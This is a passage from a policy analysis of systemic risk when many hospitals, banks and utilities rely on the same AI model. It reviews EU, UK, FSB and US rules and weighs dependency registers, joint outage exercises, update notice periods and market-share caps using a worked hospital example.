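| EU rules on technology suppliers to finance | Law since January 2025 | Let authorities make a firm stop using a critical supplier as a last resort |
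| UK rules on technology suppliers to finance | Apply to four companies since July 2026 | Let regulators set rules for those suppliers |
| FSB sound practices for AI in finance | Not binding | Ask each firm to manage its own concentration risk |
| CISA guidance for industrial plants | Voluntary | Suggests that operators keep the power to switch AI features off |
| NIST profile for critical infrastructure | Concept note | No practices published yet |

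The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, lists certain uses of AI as high-risk in Annex III. They include safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Emergency patient triage and decisions about public benefits are also on the list. Suppliers of these systems will have to manage risks, test the systems, keep records, make human oversight possible, and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Operators will have to monitor the systems and assign trained people to oversee them. These duties should make each system safer, but ten hospitals could comply with all of them while using the same model.

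The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. A high-risk system already in use on that date has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private water company that installs a model in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet the new requirements if it keeps the same design. Retraining the model could bring it under the requirements if regulators treat that as a significant change.

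The regulation also narrows what counts as a safety component. It ties a "safety function" to the purpose the supplier intends for the system, and excludes functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or better performance. The test doesn't consider how many people depend on the system, so a supplier could argue that a model for scheduling water pumps is only an efficiency tool, even if a whole city relies on it.

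Developers of general-purpose models, which companies can adapt to many tasks, got no such delay, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. They already have to document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. Developers of models that pose a "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. One criterion for systemic risk is whether a model has a high impact on the EU market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. Developers of systemic-risk models must do more testing and reporting, but they can still add customers.

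The 2026 regulation could expose hidden dependence by adding fines for breaking an existing AI Act rule. That rule requires the supplier of a high-risk system and the companies that provide its components to agree in writing on the information they will share. In the hospital example, the change might help an investigator discover that B's product runs on C's model, but only after someone thinks to investigate B.

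**EU financial rules** come closer to addressing the problem. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and insurers must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers, test their systems and report major incidents. Supervisors use the registers to identify critical suppliers, which they oversee directly. Their first list, in November 2025, contained 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A bank also has to consider whether a new contract would make it too dependent on one supplier. But that check concerns only the bank's own dependence, so ten banks could each split their work between the same two suppliers.

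The UK regulates "critical third parties", whose failure could threaten the country's financial stability. The first four, designated from 13 July 2026, are Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle. Regulators can demand information from them, assess their resilience and set rules for them, according to the UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) adds that banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans.

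These powers cover only services to the financial sector, so regulators can't use them to intervene in what Microsoft sells to hospitals. All four companies sell access to AI models, but none is mainly a model developer. A parliamentary committee had urged the Treasury to designate AI providers as well as cloud companies, according to FIN's *Government announces first critical third party designations* (2026). The Treasury can add AI providers later because the law doesn't limit the number of designated companies. Microsoft's day-long email outage came four months after its designation, which is too soon to judge whether the oversight works.

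**The FSB** published 12 draft practices for financial firms in June 2026. It asks firms to manage risks from outside AI suppliers, including concentration, and to plan how to keep their business running, according to Linklaters' *FSB seeks input on sound practices for responsible AI adoption*. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the final version appeared on 15 October. When it launched the draft, the FSB (2026) said the practices were not meant to set an international standard or to address recent risks from the most advanced models.

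Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, wrote about those risks in an August letter to finance ministers and central bankers from the G20 group of large economies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes his warning that AI-assisted cyberattacks could undermine confidence across the financial system, especially because so many firms rely on a few suppliers. He asked for better preparation but did not propose a limit on how many firms can use one supplier.

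**In the United States**, the CISA guidance describes principles that infrastructure operators "can follow". It recommends that each operator list the AI components in its own plant and the equipment that relies on them. A waterworks would learn from such a list which AI components it depends on, but not that nine other waterworks depend on the same model.

NIST's profile has made little visible progress since April 2026. In their concept note, Sheh and Stanley said it would promote visibility across the AI supply chain and address systems that keep running with reduced service after a fault. They didn't propose a limit on how many people or operators can depend on one model. The main page of NIST's AI programme, updated on 30 September, listed no draft. NIST is also revising the wider framework the profile will build on, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. That framework is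 voluntary, so the profile will probably be voluntary too.

### Registers and joint exercises

A dependency register could have revealed the problem with the ten hospitals' backups before anything failed. For each service, it would record the model and version, its developer, the cloud region where it runs and the named backup. It would also record how many people the service handles each hour and how long it can manage without the model. Sorting the entries by backup would show that ten hospitals, with 10,000 contacts an hour between them, all rely on the 2,000 places at C.

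DORA's registers are the closest existing example of a dependency register, but they list contracts, so a bank's entry for a cloud supplier needn't identify which AI model supports a particular decision. The AI Act calls for national registration of high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, but that will list the systems and won't show that ten hospitals have chosen the same one as a backup. Hospitals would also have to update a dependency register whenever a supplier changed the model, and the supervisor would have to protect it, because an attacker could use it to find where one attack could do the most damage.

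A register protects people only if somebody acts on it. The supervisor could ask some hospitals to choose another backup, or ask C to reserve more capacity and charge for it.

A joint failure exercise would check whether the backup works when several hospitals need it at once. Martin (2026) reports in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* that Bailey has asked financial firms and their suppliers to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at the same time. Hospitals could safely rehearse a shared outage at a tenth of full scale. C would set aside 200 of its 2,000 spare places, and A's five hospitals would each send it 100 contacts an hour. C would turn away 300 of the 500, as it would 3,000 of 5,000 in a real outage. The main models would still be running, so they could answer the contacts that C rejected.

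The same exercise could test how the hospitals respond after a model has been giving wrong answers. Organisers could announce that every answer from the past two days is suspect, then measure how long the hospitals take to stop using the model and trace the affected patients. Tracing patients is harder than switching to a backup, because the hospitals need records of which version was used for each patient.

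Exercises take staff time, and suppliers may not want to reveal their spare capacity to customers or competitors. A supervisor could run the exercise and keep the figures confidential. But the hospitals may discover the shortage and do nothing about it unless the supervisor can also require changes.

### Notice of model changes

Some suppliers already tell customers before replacing a model. A general rule might require 30 days' notice and let critical services stay on the old version during that time. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep documentation up to date for companies that build on those models, but it doesn't set a notice period for changes.

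Advance notice of an update limits how many people a fault can reach only if operators switch at different times. Suppose A announces an update that will wrongly downgrade 1 contact in 1,000, and staff need five days to recognise the fault and withdraw the update. If all five of A's hospitals wait 30 days and then switch together, the fault reaches 600,000 contacts and harms 600 people. If one hospital switches each week, the fault reaches 120,000 contacts and harms 120 people.

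A is in the best position to arrange this, because the hospitals don't know each other's plans. It would treat hospitals as the groups in a staged rollout, and could change the order each time so that the same patients aren't always the first exposed to a new version. Five days is optimistic for finding a fault that is hard to recognise. If it takes three weeks, three hospitals will have the new version by then. Urgent security fixes also need a faster route.

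### Caps on share

A cap would limit reach directly by stopping any one model from serving more than a set share of a sector. US banking law is a partial precedent. It generally prevents a bank from buying another if the combined bank would hold more than 10% of the country's deposits. But a bank can still pass 10% by attracting customers, so a successful bank never has to turn savers away.

A strict cap on the share of customers each AI model can serve would turn some customers away from the best model, which can lower the quality of care. Suppose the ten hospitals handle 240,000 contacts a day. The best model causes harm in 1 of every 1,000 contacts, and two other models each cause harm in 2 of every 1,000. A 40% cap leaves four hospitals on the best model and moves the other six to the alternatives.

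| | Everyone uses the best model | 40% cap |
|---|---|---|
| People harmed by everyday mistakes, per day | 240 | 384 |
| People harmed if a fault in one model affects 1 contact in 10 for five days | 120,000 | 48,000 at most |

The cap adds about 53,000 everyday harms a year. It reduces the largest single failure by 72,000 harms, but the alternative models can also develop serious faults, so the cap may not reduce the total harm from such faults over many years. The cap is easier to justify if the region can cope with losing four hospitals' models but not all ten. It is also easier to justify if the alternatives are better. If they harmed 1.1 contacts in 1,000, the cap would add only about 5,000 everyday harms a year.

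A supervisor would also have to decide what a cap should count. A 50% cap on main models would change nothing in the original example, because A and B each serve exactly half the hospitals. It would not count C, which all ten hospitals name as their backup. If the cap counted brands, B could resell C's model without adding to C's share. Even a cap on the underlying models would work better against outages and bad updates than against shared mistakes, since models from different companies often give the same wrong answer.

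Someone would also have to choose which hospitals get the best model. Accepting hospitals in the order they apply would favour those with the most staff to handle paperwork, while an auction would favour the richest. The supervisor could give priority to hospitals whose patients would lose most from a weaker model, but it would need reliable results for each model at each hospital.

A less drastic rule would let suppliers grow past the threshold if they and their customers met extra conditions. For instance, a supplier whose model served more than 40% of a region's hospitals might have to release every update to one hospital at a time. The hospitals might have to show, in a joint exercise, that they could handle their urgent patients if they all lost the model at once. Hospitals could then keep the best model, but would have to pay for enough staff or backup capacity to manage without it.
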